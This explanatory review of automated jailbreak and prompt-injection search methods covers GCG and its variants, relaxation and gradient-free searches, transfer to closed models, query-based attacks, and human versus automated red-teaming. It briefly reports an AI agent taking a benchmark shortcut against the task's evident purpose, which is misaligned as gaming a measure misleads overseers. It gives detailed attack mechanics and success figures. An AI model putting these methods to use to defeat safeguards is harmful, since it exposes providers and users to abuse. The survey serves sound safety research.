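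To measure how common adversarial prompts are, researchers must first define the distribution of prompts they sample from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a method called RARETRAP to ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The method defines the distribution with a fixed rule that turns random numbers into prompts. It then raises the threshold for severe behaviour in steps. For example, if a tenth of the prompts that pass each threshold also pass the next, six steps are enough to estimate a rate of one in a million without drawing millions of prompts.

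RARETRAP found prompts that made all twelve models use excessive computing resources, a behaviour that is easier to measure than harm. The estimated probability of this behaviour varied substantially between models and also changed with the distribution of prompts. No one seems to have published a comparable estimate for jailbreaks of a leading model.

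## How do search algorithms find adversarial prompts?

An automated search starts with some text, often just a row of exclamation marks, and changes it until the loss is low enough. The gradient doesn't reliably predict which token swaps will lower the loss, so the best-known methods use it only to pick candidate swaps, then run the model to check them. Other methods search among mixtures of tokens, where gradients work well, and then try to convert the result to real text while keeping the loss low. Some methods use no gradients and test a large number of changes instead.

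### From estimates to tests

HotFlip (2018) makes the single swap with the best gradient estimate and never runs the model to check the result, as Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) explain in *TROPT*, an open-source collection of search methods. In the earlier example, where an attacker replaces "usual" to make "midnight" more likely, HotFlip would choose "express" and raise the loss by 2 instead of lowering it.

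AutoPrompt (2020) uses the estimates to shortlist tokens, then runs the model on them. With a shortlist of three, it would test "express", "slow" and "late" and choose "late", which lowers the loss by 1.25. It would miss the best word, "last", because its gradient estimate ranked fourth.

ARCA (2023) tries to improve the shortlist by averaging the gradient over several different tokens in the position, so the estimates depend less on the token that happens to be there. In the example, averaging over "usual" and its four replacements gives a gradient of −0.2 for x and −0.84 for y, instead of −3 and 0. The estimate for "last" becomes about −1.3, so "last" moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top and "late" comes second, which are their correct places. The example makes ARCA look more accurate than it would be in practice, because it averages over every available word, whereas the version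 in TROPT samples 32 tokens from the whole vocabulary.

AutoPrompt and ARCA pick a position and test token swaps only there. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which tests swaps at all positions in the same step.

### One step of GCG

Suppose a railway company has the weights of its own chatbot and wants to know whether added text can make it guess departure times. A tester takes the question "When does the last train leave tomorrow?", adds 20 exclamation marks after it and sets "My best guess is" as the target. The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, a step goes like this:

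1. Run the model on the prompt followed by the target, compute the loss, and work backwards to get the gradient for every possible token at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This leaves 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random. Each gives a new prompt that differs from the current one in a single token.
4. Run the model on all 512 prompts and compute their exact losses.
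5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss, even if it is worse than the old one, and start again.

For example, if the loss begins at 9.2, the best of the 512 prompts might have "platform" in the seventh position and a loss of 8.9. The next step starts from that prompt.

The shortlist does not have to be good. If only 1 per cent of its swaps lower the loss, the chance that a batch of 512 contains at least one of them is

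$$1 - 0.99^{512} \approx 0.994.$$

If only 0.1 per cent do, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, so many steps bring no improvement.

The prompt's tokens must also stay the same when they are converted to text and back. If the search puts the tokens "mid" and "night" next to each other, the software that splits text into tokens may merge them into the single token "midnight", and the model then receives a different prompt from the one the search tested. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG filters out such candidates.

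Each step takes 513 forward passes (runs of the model) and one backward calculation. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the backward calculation takes about as much compute as a forward pass. By that estimate, a step is equivalent to 514 forward passes, and the standard 500 steps are equivalent to 257,000. (Hu and colleagues print ten times this figure, but the rest of their arithmetic fits 257,000.) In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) say that attacks that search over real tokens typically take more than 100,000 model calls.

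These calls go to a copy of the model on the attacker's own hardware, which can process many prompts at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif timed 500 steps of GCG against Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on one graphics card. Their code took about 60 minutes, while a popular implementation of the same algorithm took about 149.

### Why a small change mattered

GCG differs very little from AutoPrompt, but it worked far better when Zou and colleagues compared them. They gave both methods 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 tests per step. In one task, each method tried to make a model output an exact string, for each of 100 harmful strings from AdvBench. In another, each method used 25 requests at once to find a single suffix, which is text added after a request, and Zou and colleagues then tried that suffix on 100 new requests.

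| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna 7B | Exact strings, Llama 2 7B | New requests, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 84% |

The choice of position may matter so much because AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position in each step. Suppose that at some stage only 4 of the 20 positions have a swap that lowers the loss. AutoPrompt picks one of the other 16 in 80 per cent of steps and wastes all its tests in those steps. GCG spreads its 512 tests over all the positions, so about 100 of them fall on the 4 useful ones in every step. AutoPrompt also has only 256 shortlisted swaps at its chosen position, fewer than the number of tests it may run.

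The change made much less difference on easier tasks. When Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request and counted any attempt to comply as a success, AutoPrompt succeeded on 95 per cent of requests against Vicuna and GCG on 99 per cent. An attacker in 2020 might therefore have done reasonably well using AutoPrompt against a weakly defended model.

### Searching between tokens

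GBDA and PEZ both use continuous relaxation, and neither ever produced an exact string in that test. They avoid the hundreds of tests GCG runs at each step, but they have to convert continuous values back into tokens, and the projection gap means the resulting prompt may work less well.

GBDA (2021) keeps a table with a probability for every token at every position. At each step it draws random samples from the table, each close to a single token per position, and uses the gradient to adjust the probabilities. Geisler and colleagues point out that nothing in this procedure makes the table itself settle on one token at each position. If only one combination of 20 tokens works, and the table gives each of those tokens a probability of 40 per cent, the chance of drawing the whole combination is $0.4^{20}$, or about one in 90 million. The version of GBDA in TROPT draws 100 final prompts and keeps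 the best.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, which converts to real tokens throughout the search. PEZ keeps a prompt of real tokens and a continuous copy of it. At each step, it computes the gradient at the real tokens, uses it to move the copy, and replaces each real token with the one nearest to the copy. Suppose "slow" has its embedding at 0 on a line and "late" at 1, and each step moves the copy 0.2 towards "late". After three steps the copy is at 0.6, closer to "late" than to "slow", so the prompt changes to "late". A method that rounded the copy itself after every step would return to 0 each time and never leave "slow". Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of networks whose weights can have only two values.

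"Hard Prompts Made Easy" mainly uses PEZ to find text that would make an image generator recreate a picture. For one picture, the text included "milkyway" and "campfire", its two main subjects. On one collection of pictures, eight tokens from PEZ scored 0.697 for similarity to the original, close to the 0.707 scored by a tool that used about 77 tokens and a bank of ready-made phrases. This task is probably easier than forcing a model to output an exact string, because each relevant word can improve the picture on its own. PEZ never tests alternative tokens before it changes the prompt, so a misleading gradient can lead it to the wrong token, as can happen with HotFlip.

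Geisler and colleagues showed that relaxation can work on chatbots if the search limits the mixing. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), also gives each token a weight at each position but adjusts the weights directly. Suppose the weights at one position are 40 per cent for "last", 35 for "late" and 25 for "night", and a gradient step changes them to 80, 40 and −5. These no longer form a valid mixture, since one is negative and they add up to 115. PGD finds the nearest valid mixture by subtracting the same amount from each weight and setting any negative result to zero. Subtracting 10 leaves 70, 30 and 0, so "night" drops out.

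When the weights are spread too evenly, a further projection shifts them towards a single token, for example to an 80/20 split between two tokens. PGD then takes the token with the largest weight at each position, tests the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. In one attack, this narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. Even so, PGD sometimes took many steps to find a better text.

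After one minute per prompt on Vicuna, PGD had succeeded on 87 per cent of prompts, GCG on 83 per cent and GBDA on 40 per cent. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD can reach the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. This speedup depends partly on running PGD on 25 prompts in parallel and dividing the time between them. They also tuned PGD on Vicuna with half of the 100 test prompts.

Hu and colleagues control the mixing differently in their method, adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC). The number of tokens that each position may mix depends on how many target tokens the model still gets wrong:

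$$S = e^{\text{number of wrong target tokens}}$$

When ten tokens are wrong, each position in the prompt may mix about 22,000 tokens, which hardly restricts the search. When three are wrong, the limit is about 20, and when none are wrong it is one, so the prompt is already real text. The search can therefore move freely while it is far from the target, but must narrow each position toward a single token as it gets close.

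ADC runs 16 searches from different starting points and stops when one succeeds. Each step takes as much computation as three forward passes, so 5,000 steps from 16 starting points take at most 240,000 forward passes, or 93 per cent of a full GCG run. A variant, ADC+, uses eight starting points and, if they all fail, runs GCG for 100 more steps from the best result. It needs at most 67 per cent as much computation as GCG. Against Llama 2, ADC+ succeeded on 96.5 per cent of 520 AdvBench requests in an average of 8.2 minutes, while GCG succeeded on 53.8 per cent in 20.6 minutes. Against Vicuna, where GCG already succeeded on 99.4 per cent, ADC+ mainly saved time.

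### Searching without gradients

A search that only compares losses needs no gradient, so it can use any score a program can compute. For example, a judge could score the finished answer, so the attacker would not need a formula for harm. The attacker also needs less access to the model, though how much less depends on the score.

Random search makes a change, tests it and keeps it if the loss falls. The version in TROPT tries 128 changes per step. It starts by replacing four neighbouring tokens at once, then replaces shorter blocks as the search goes on. If the loss has not improved for 50 steps, it discards the whole text and starts again.

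Genetic search maintains a population of prompts. It combines parts of different prompts, changes some tokens at random and keeps the best results. Combining prompts could help where single swaps fail, as in the "night owl" example. The search could combine "night bird" and "early owl" into "night owl" if both were in the population at the same time, but selection wouldn't favor either one.

Another method builds the text from left to right. BEAST (2024) draws each new token from those to which the model assigns a high probability, and keeps the partial texts with the lowest loss. This finds a fairly low loss quickly, but the search ends once the text reaches its full length.

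### Comparisons with equal computing budgets

Papers that introduce a new method usually report that it beats GCG, but they use different models, targets and settings. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore compared 14 methods under the same conditions. They attacked four open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, with 15 harmful requests and three random starts for each request. Every run could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as a standard GCG run uses. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached in a run and averaged the ranks, so a method that always ranked first would score 1.

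PAL came first with an average rank of about 3, followed by MAC at 3.5, GCG at 4.5 and RAL at 5. HotFlip came last by a clear margin. A difference in average rank of less than 1.48 could be due to chance, so PAL is probably better than GCG, but MAC may not be better than GCG.

PAL and MAC are small modifications of GCG. MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and PAL changes how the search samples its candidates. Both also test fewer prompts per step than GCG (256 for MAC and 128 for PAL), so they can take more steps within the same budget. When Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's settings with MAC's gradient, the result ranked slightly above both, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

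RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. It ranked about two places below PAL and roughly matched GCG. So the gradient helps, but a well-designed search can make up for its absence, at least in this test. The ordinary random search described above, which also uses no gradients, did worse than RAL.

GBDA and PEZ again did poorly, but the comparison left out PGD and ADC, the relaxations designed to fix their main weakness. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on a different problem, pushing a planted passage to the top of search results, the methods ranked in a very similar order (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order). With a thirtieth of the computing budget, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.58.

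### Search methods written by AI agents

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to invent better search methods rather than write adversarial prompts directly. The agents read the code and results of 33 published methods, wrote a new method, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

The benchmark used deliberately harmless targets of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The search could choose 15 input tokens to make the model output the target, using at most $10^{17}$ operations. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the test should measure little besides how good the search is.

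As a baseline, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a program that adjusts settings automatically, running 100 trials of each on Qwen 2.5 7B. The lowest loss was 1.41. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat that with its sixth method and eventually reached 0.12.

Those figures come from the targets used for development. The table shows the losses on new targets for GCG with its default settings, the best tuned method (a GCG variant called I-GCG) and the agent's version 82.

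| Model | GCG | Best tuned method | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

These appear to be average losses per target token, since the weakest methods' losses are about what blind guessing would give for one token. If so, a loss of 0.27 means the model typically gives each target token a probability of 76 per cent, and a loss of 2.24 means 11 per cent.

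The large improvement is specific to Qwen. Across all five models, the agent's method had a loss 26 per cent lower than that of the best tuned method. On Llama 2 it did worse than ordinary GCG, even though the agent had used Llama 2 for more than 40 of its 100 experiments. The comparison also favours the agent somewhat, because Optuna tuned the older methods on Qwen alone. But the agent's method also had a much lower loss than the tuned one on Llama 3, which neither the agent nor Optuna had used.

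Version 82 consists mostly of known parts. The agent built it on ADC and added a mild form of the gradient adjustment that Li, Guo and colleagues had borrowed from image attacks. The agent also summed the losses of the parallel searches instead of averaging them, so that running more searches would not shrink each one's steps. Summing the losses with ADC alone gave a poor loss of 9.1, but the full combination did well after many adjustments to its settings. The agent's more original ideas were ways to perturb a search that had stopped improving, but the methods that used them never beat version 82.

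The agents depended heavily on the library of published methods. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the library, but only 2.12 when it started with just GCG and internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Each experiment ran a complete attack, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the agents might have been more inventive if they could have examined a search while it was running.

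The comparison also included relaxation methods. Averaged over the five models, PGD (4.44) and ADC (4.47) with their published settings scored about the same as GCG (4.43), while GBDA and PEZ did much worse, at about 11. The newer relaxations therefore overcame much of the projection gap, but the large efficiency gains their inventors reported did not carry over to random targets. Gradient-free methods also did badly, with 10.5 for a genetic search and 12.3 for a random one. The comparison did not include RAL, and Panfilov and colleagues had removed parts designed for jailbreaks, such as the random search's hand-written template.

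### The answer most searches missed

The benchmark has an easy solution. The prompt can have 15 tokens and the target has only ten, so the prompt can include the target and use the other five tokens to ask the model to repeat it. Anyone who can use a chatbot could write such a prompt, but most of the published methods ended with average losses above 4.

A search that changes one token at a time probably misses this solution because its parts help little on their own. A request to repeat something doesn't help until the right text follows it, and a target token may do little without the request. The search would need to pass through several prompts that look no better than the current one.

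Of the four agents that Panfilov and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.5 used the shortcut. Within eight attempts, it put the target into the search's starting text. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any genuine search method achieved. Panfilov and colleagues excluded the result and told the agent not to use the shortcut, since they wanted better search methods. The other agents may have missed the shortcut or stuck to the evident purpose of the task.

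The shortcut would not help a jailbreaker, but it is obvious to a person and most algorithms still can't find it. Like Carlini and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, this shows that a failed search is weak evidence of how hard a model is to steer.

### Why searches still fail

A search over tokens gets stuck in a local minimum when no single swap lowers the loss but changing several tokens at once would. Most methods have some way to escape. GCG accepts the best of its 512 candidates even if the loss goes up, ADC takes very large steps, and GASLITE, another method in TROPT, changes seven tokens per step. Restarting from different text also helps, but each restart uses part of the budget.

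Many relaxations keep the weights positive by passing them through a function called softmax. Hu and colleagues show that the gradient for a token then shrinks in proportion to its weight, so a weight that has fallen close to zero can hardly rise again, even if the rest of the prompt has changed and the token would now be useful. ADC avoids softmax for this reason.

A search can also fit its target too closely. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix against four models and tested it on others during the search. Its success on the other models rose for the first half of the run, then began to fall as the search continued. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with prompt length. Longer prompts always lowered the loss on the network that PEZ used for its search, but beyond about 16 tokens they no longer improved the image generator's pictures.

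A suffix optimised for many requests at once seems to work more often than one optimised for a single request, perhaps because it depends less on the exact wording of any one target. Against Llama 2, suffixes that GCG built for a single request worked on that request in 56 per cent of cases. One suffix built for 25 requests worked on 84 per cent of requests outside that set. Building it took more computation, because each candidate had to be tested on up to 25 requests.

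Finally, lowering the loss only helps if the target is a good stand-in for the behaviour the attacker wants. Across the 14 methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, those that reached a lower loss tended to produce more harmful answers (a correlation of 0.90). But attacks can succeed without a low loss. Geisler and colleagues found that GBDA barely raised the probability of its targets, yet 40 per cent of its attacks counted as successful after a minute. Some of these attacks may have been miscounted, since the researchers judged success by matching text patterns in the answers.

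Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether a different loss or target would help. They ran MAC against Gemma 3 and tried each resulting suffix on 100 new requests. Changing the loss formula didn't consistently help. Replacing the standard target, an agreeable opening, with text written by a copy of Gemma with its refusals removed made the typical suffix more than 1.5 times as effective. Starting the search from a readable instruction to comply, instead of random tokens, more than doubled effectiveness, though results varied widely between runs. A jailbreak template handwritten by other researchers did best, but most of its success came from the template itself, not from the search.

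## How do limited access and hard search shape the attacks people use?

In most of the searches described so far, the attacker had the model's weights. Someone who wants to attack ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually has only a chat box or an API key. They can't compute gradients, often can't see token probabilities, and can't make hundreds of thousands of attempts without running up a bill or risking a ban.

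These limits favor some attacks over others. An attacker without gradients can build a prompt on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers to the target. If the target returns token probabilities, the attacker can use them to search for a prompt on the target itself. If it returns only text, testing new ideas makes more sense than testing new tokens, because a full reply often shows why an idea failed but rarely whether a single token helped.

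### Building the attack on a different model

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to build suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbot models, and then tried them on commercial models. They built the suffixes with 25 requests and tested them on 388 others.

| Target | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
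| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Three of the four suffixes were short, and the fourth was made by joining them. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, which is inconsistent with the 87.9 and 53.6 per cent given elsewhere in its text. The attack had more chances to succeed against PaLM-2 than against the other models, because the researchers checked eight of PaLM-2's answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

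Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did badly against the suffixes because Vicuna had learned from its answers, which made Vicuna a partial copy. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer better when the attacker builds them on a copy of the target model. But copying doesn't explain why the suffixes worked about as often on Claude 1 as on GPT-4. The researchers add that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

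For Claude, they also suspected that a filter screened messages before the model read them. They said the filter was in the chat interface and not in the API, so it could not explain a low rate measured through the API.

Making a copy on purpose is a better test of the copying explanation. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained an open model on a target model's answers to harmless prompts. Attacks built on the retrained model transferred to the target more often, which supports the explanation for Vicuna. An attacker may therefore be able to build a better practice model from answers to harmless prompts, which no provider would think to refuse. Angell and colleagues also found that transfer depends on how similarly the two models represent text internally and how strong the attack is on the model it came from.

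### Why some suffixes transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of four open-weight models to explain why suffixes transfer. They used GCG to build 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests.

Their main measure relies on a refusal direction. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Researchers average these vectors over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtract:

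$$v = \text{average}(a_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{average}(a_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Adding v to the activations for a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it, and removing v from the activations for a harmful prompt makes refusal less likely. The dot product of a prompt's activations with v is therefore a rough measure of how strongly the prompt triggers refusal. For example, if a request scored 8 on its own and 3 with a suffix, the suffix would have moved it 5 units away from refusal.

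Requests that initially scored low were easier to jailbreak with a borrowed suffix, and suffixes with a larger push transferred better. Changes in other directions had a smaller effect, which varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the new request hardly mattered, explaining at most 4.8 per cent of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

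These findings help explain why attacks transfer between models. If several models have learned to refuse in a similar way, text that weakens refusal in one may weaken it in another, whatever the request. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to the less strongly aligned Qwen 2.5 than in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a competition where people wrote the prompts. An attacker might therefore do better to practise on a model that is hard to beat, although each success would take longer.

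### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Suffixes built on small open models now rarely work on the leading closed ones. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks on six models, using the same 100 harmful requests. Each suffix method had 15 attempts per request and succeeded if any attempt worked. For comparison, they also sent each plain request 15 times.

On GPT-3.5, 99 per cent of requests succeeded with GCG's suffixes, but 56 per cent succeeded without them, through persistence alone. On GPT-4o, 15 per cent succeeded with the suffixes and 7 per cent without. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 2 per cent with the suffixes and 5 per cent without, so the suffixes did not help. Another transferred method reached 44 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9 per cent on GPT-4o, so a low rate for GCG does not rule out transfer by other methods.

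Newer models have been even harder to attack. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that transferred GCG prompts succeeded on 31 per cent of requests against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5. Their method, which keeps the prompt readable and aims for any reply with the intended meaning rather than one fixed opening, succeeded on up to 47 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 19 per cent against GPT-5.

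Improving the search on the practice model can still leave success rates low on closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a suffix method that beat GCG on every closed model tested. The suffix, built on Vicuna, had a success rate of 82 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low.

Transfer rates from different papers are hard to compare because the number of attempts, the suffixes and the judge can all change the result. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports GCG transfer rates of 15.5 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 17 per cent on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was slightly easier to attack in that paper. Its GPT-3.5 rate is less than a sixth of the one Luo and Han found. If a paper does not also test the plain requests, its rate may mostly measure how often the model would have answered without the suffix.

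The relationship between the model an attack is built on and the model it targets seems to matter a great deal. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to build prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They took injections that had worked on that model and planted them, unchanged, in material that other models read while using tools.

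| Target | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Injections built for many tasks did worse on the source model but better on larger models from the same family, presumably because they depended less on the details of any one case.

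An attacker who can't afford many queries to a large closed model can also practise on a cheaper model from the same family. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that hide in an assistant's stored memory, including how well prompts built against GPT-5-mini work unchanged on GPT-5. The success rate fell only from 80 to 70 per cent with one kind of memory, from 60 to 35 per cent with another, and from 85 per cent to zero with a third, perhaps because the third system needs text in a more exact format. The attacker may therefore have to match the victim's memory system as well as the model.

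Attacks on payment agents were less successful. In *APort Vault* (2026), researchers replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models acting as payment agents. At levels 2 to 4 of the benchmark, 83 of the attacks got at least one model to make a payment it should not have made. Of these, 43 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five.

Prompts written by people can transfer more widely. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical prompts among the successful attacks in their competition. The group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and every prompt in it presented the task as a simulation under the attacker's control. The researchers suspect that such attacks exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions. But participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so this is a less strict test of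 transfer than replaying a fixed suffix.

### Searching on the target itself

An attacker who can get scores from the target doesn't have to rely on attacks transferring from another model. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) split each step of GCG into making a shortlist of token swaps and testing them. Only the testing needs the real target, so the attacker can make the shortlist on a local model.

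At each step, their method takes the best prompt found so far and creates 8,192 variations, each with one token changed. The local model scores all of them, which uses only the attacker's computing time. The method then sends the 32 with the lowest loss to the target and adds the best results to a list of 128 promising prompts. If a prompt stops improving, the search can go back to another one on the list.

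The researchers compared this query-based search with pure transfer on a strict task, making a model output an exact string. With Vicuna 13B as the local model and Vicuna 7B as the target, the search succeeded on 38.8 per cent of the strings and pure transfer on none. Transfer is therefore limited even between closely related models. A transferred suffix may weaken refusal in general, but it rarely controls the exact words that follow.

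The search got a version of GPT-3.5, accessed through OpenAI's API, to output 79.6 per cent of 574 harmful strings for at most 10 cents each. With a limit of 20 cents, the figure was 86 per cent. All 574 attempts together cost $80. The local model, Mistral 7B, had no safety training and so no refusal for a suffix to overcome. That would have made it useless for pure transfer, but it could still predict which swaps were worth paying to test.

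The figures make the search look somewhat better than it was. In 28 per cent of cases no search was needed, because the researchers started from a prompt that repeated the target string and the model continued the repetition. Most of the algorithms in Panfilov and colleagues' benchmark missed this shortcut. The target was also a text-completion model, not a chatbot. The attacker must already know the string, so the method is better suited to planting a command than to obtaining information.

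When the attacker could choose 20 tokens, the search succeeded on 97.9 per cent of target strings of up to 20 tokens, but its success rate fell sharply for longer ones. Fort's counting argument predicts such a limit, since an attacker can't force arbitrary text longer than their own input.

Hayase and colleagues also tried searching without a local model. Their method tests one random token swap at each position, then tries more tokens at the position where the loss fell most. It needed half as many queries as ordinary random swaps. Their attacks succeeded almost every time against OpenAI's content-moderation service, which returns scores for categories of harmful text.

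Providers can make this kind of search harder by returning less information. Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped giving customers the probabilities of tokens in their own prompts. The researchers worked around this by combining other features of the API, and OpenAI blocked that method in March 2024. As of May 2024, an attacker could still recover the probabilities, but only with many more queries. A chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities, although its replies contain other information.

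### Searching over meanings

A passenger who wants the railway chatbot to guess a departure time might ask for a typical evening timetable, say they only need a rough idea, or request a story about someone catching the last train. There may be a few dozen different ideas like these worth trying, and the chatbot's reason for refusing one can suggest the next.

A refusal helps an attacker much less when they are searching over tokens than when they are trying different ideas. Most of the candidates in a token search are also gibberish, which a filter or a human reader could notice, while a request for a story looks like any other message. Searching over ideas also leaves fewer candidates to test, but nobody can list all the ideas, so the attacker has to be able to think of them.

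Attackers can use language models to do some of the work of devising attacks. In a method called tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), one model writes several versions of an attack, a second scores the target's replies, and the first revises the most promising versions. Hofer and colleagues compared TAP with GCG on 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action.

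Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in about 45 per cent of tests and GCG in about 24 per cent, although GCG had the model's weights. A run of GCG tested up to 204,800 candidates (800 steps of 256), whereas TAP's settings allowed only about a hundred. TAP took 0.6 hours per run and GCG 1.5. For a single attack meant to work on many tasks, the difference was 2.4 against 21.9 hours. (These times leave out what the attacker pays for the models that write and score the prompts.)

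GCG's gradients may not have helped in this setting. When Hofer and colleagues replaced them with random choices, the success rate on two of the four kinds of task was about 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary GCG.

The methods succeeded with very different texts. GCG surrounded the attacker's instruction with mostly meaningless tokens. TAP wrote coherent messages, and claiming authority often worked against Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims and continued with the user's task. The attacks that succeeded against it fitted the attacker's action into the user's existing request, which requires more understanding of the situation than a token search provides.

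These attacks rarely succeeded, though. TAP's success rate on GPT-5 was just under 5 per cent, and the rate for GCG injections transferred from open models stayed below 1 per cent.

Language models have weaknesses as attackers, and some refuse to write attacks. Before the researchers reworded GPT-5-mini's instructions, its refusals left 37 per cent of the final results in unsuccessful searches empty. Sometimes it wrote an injection in the right format but included a warning to the target not to trust the injection. The scoring model was also unreliable. Only 52.3 per cent of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that it judged successful actually were, so the search often kept working on failures or stopped too soon.

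A stronger attacker model makes a large difference when one text has to work on many tasks. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised the success rate of such attacks on Qwen3-4B from 10.7 to 45.2 per cent. For attacks on a single known task, the rate rose only from 36.6 to 44.6 per cent. If this pattern holds for later models, these automated attacks will improve as models do, even if nobody invents a better search method.

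### Do people still attack better than machines?

Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that manual attacks on language models still beat automated ones at finding the worst inputs. The opposite had long been true for image classifiers. They argue that many successful attacks on language models depend on playing a role, building up a conversation or exploiting social habits, which are hard to express as a loss function. As evidence that manual attacks do better, they cite *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues. People in that study could use several turns of conversation, while GCG writes a single message, so part of any human advantage over GCG may come from the extra turns.

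Luo and Han's experiment removes that difference by requiring every attack to fit in a single message. It includes suffixes, language-model attackers, and templates, which people write once and can reuse for any request.

| Attack | Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 80 | 11% | 9% |
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| Best template that assigns a persona | 5 | 0% | 1% |
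| Best template that disguises the request | 36 | 98% | 60% |
| TAP | 80 | 36% | 17% |
| ReNeLLM, another language-model attacker | 80 | 87% | 12% |

The best template, which hides the request inside a different kind of task, beat both language-model attackers with fewer than half as many attempts. This fits what Rando and colleagues claim. But results depended heavily on the template. Personas had worked on at least 95 per cent of requests against Vicuna, yet on the newer models they did worse than asking plainly, probably because developers had trained those models to recognise them. Other templates may also stop working within a year. The evidence is limited too, because an automatic judge scored all the answers and the two target models are no longer among the strongest.

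People also improve automated attacks with little effort. When GCG's suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of Zou's colleagues spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and succeeded on nearly all of them.

In other comparisons, automated attacks do better than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the two on the same set of security challenges. Automated attempts had the higher success rate on most challenges, particularly those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

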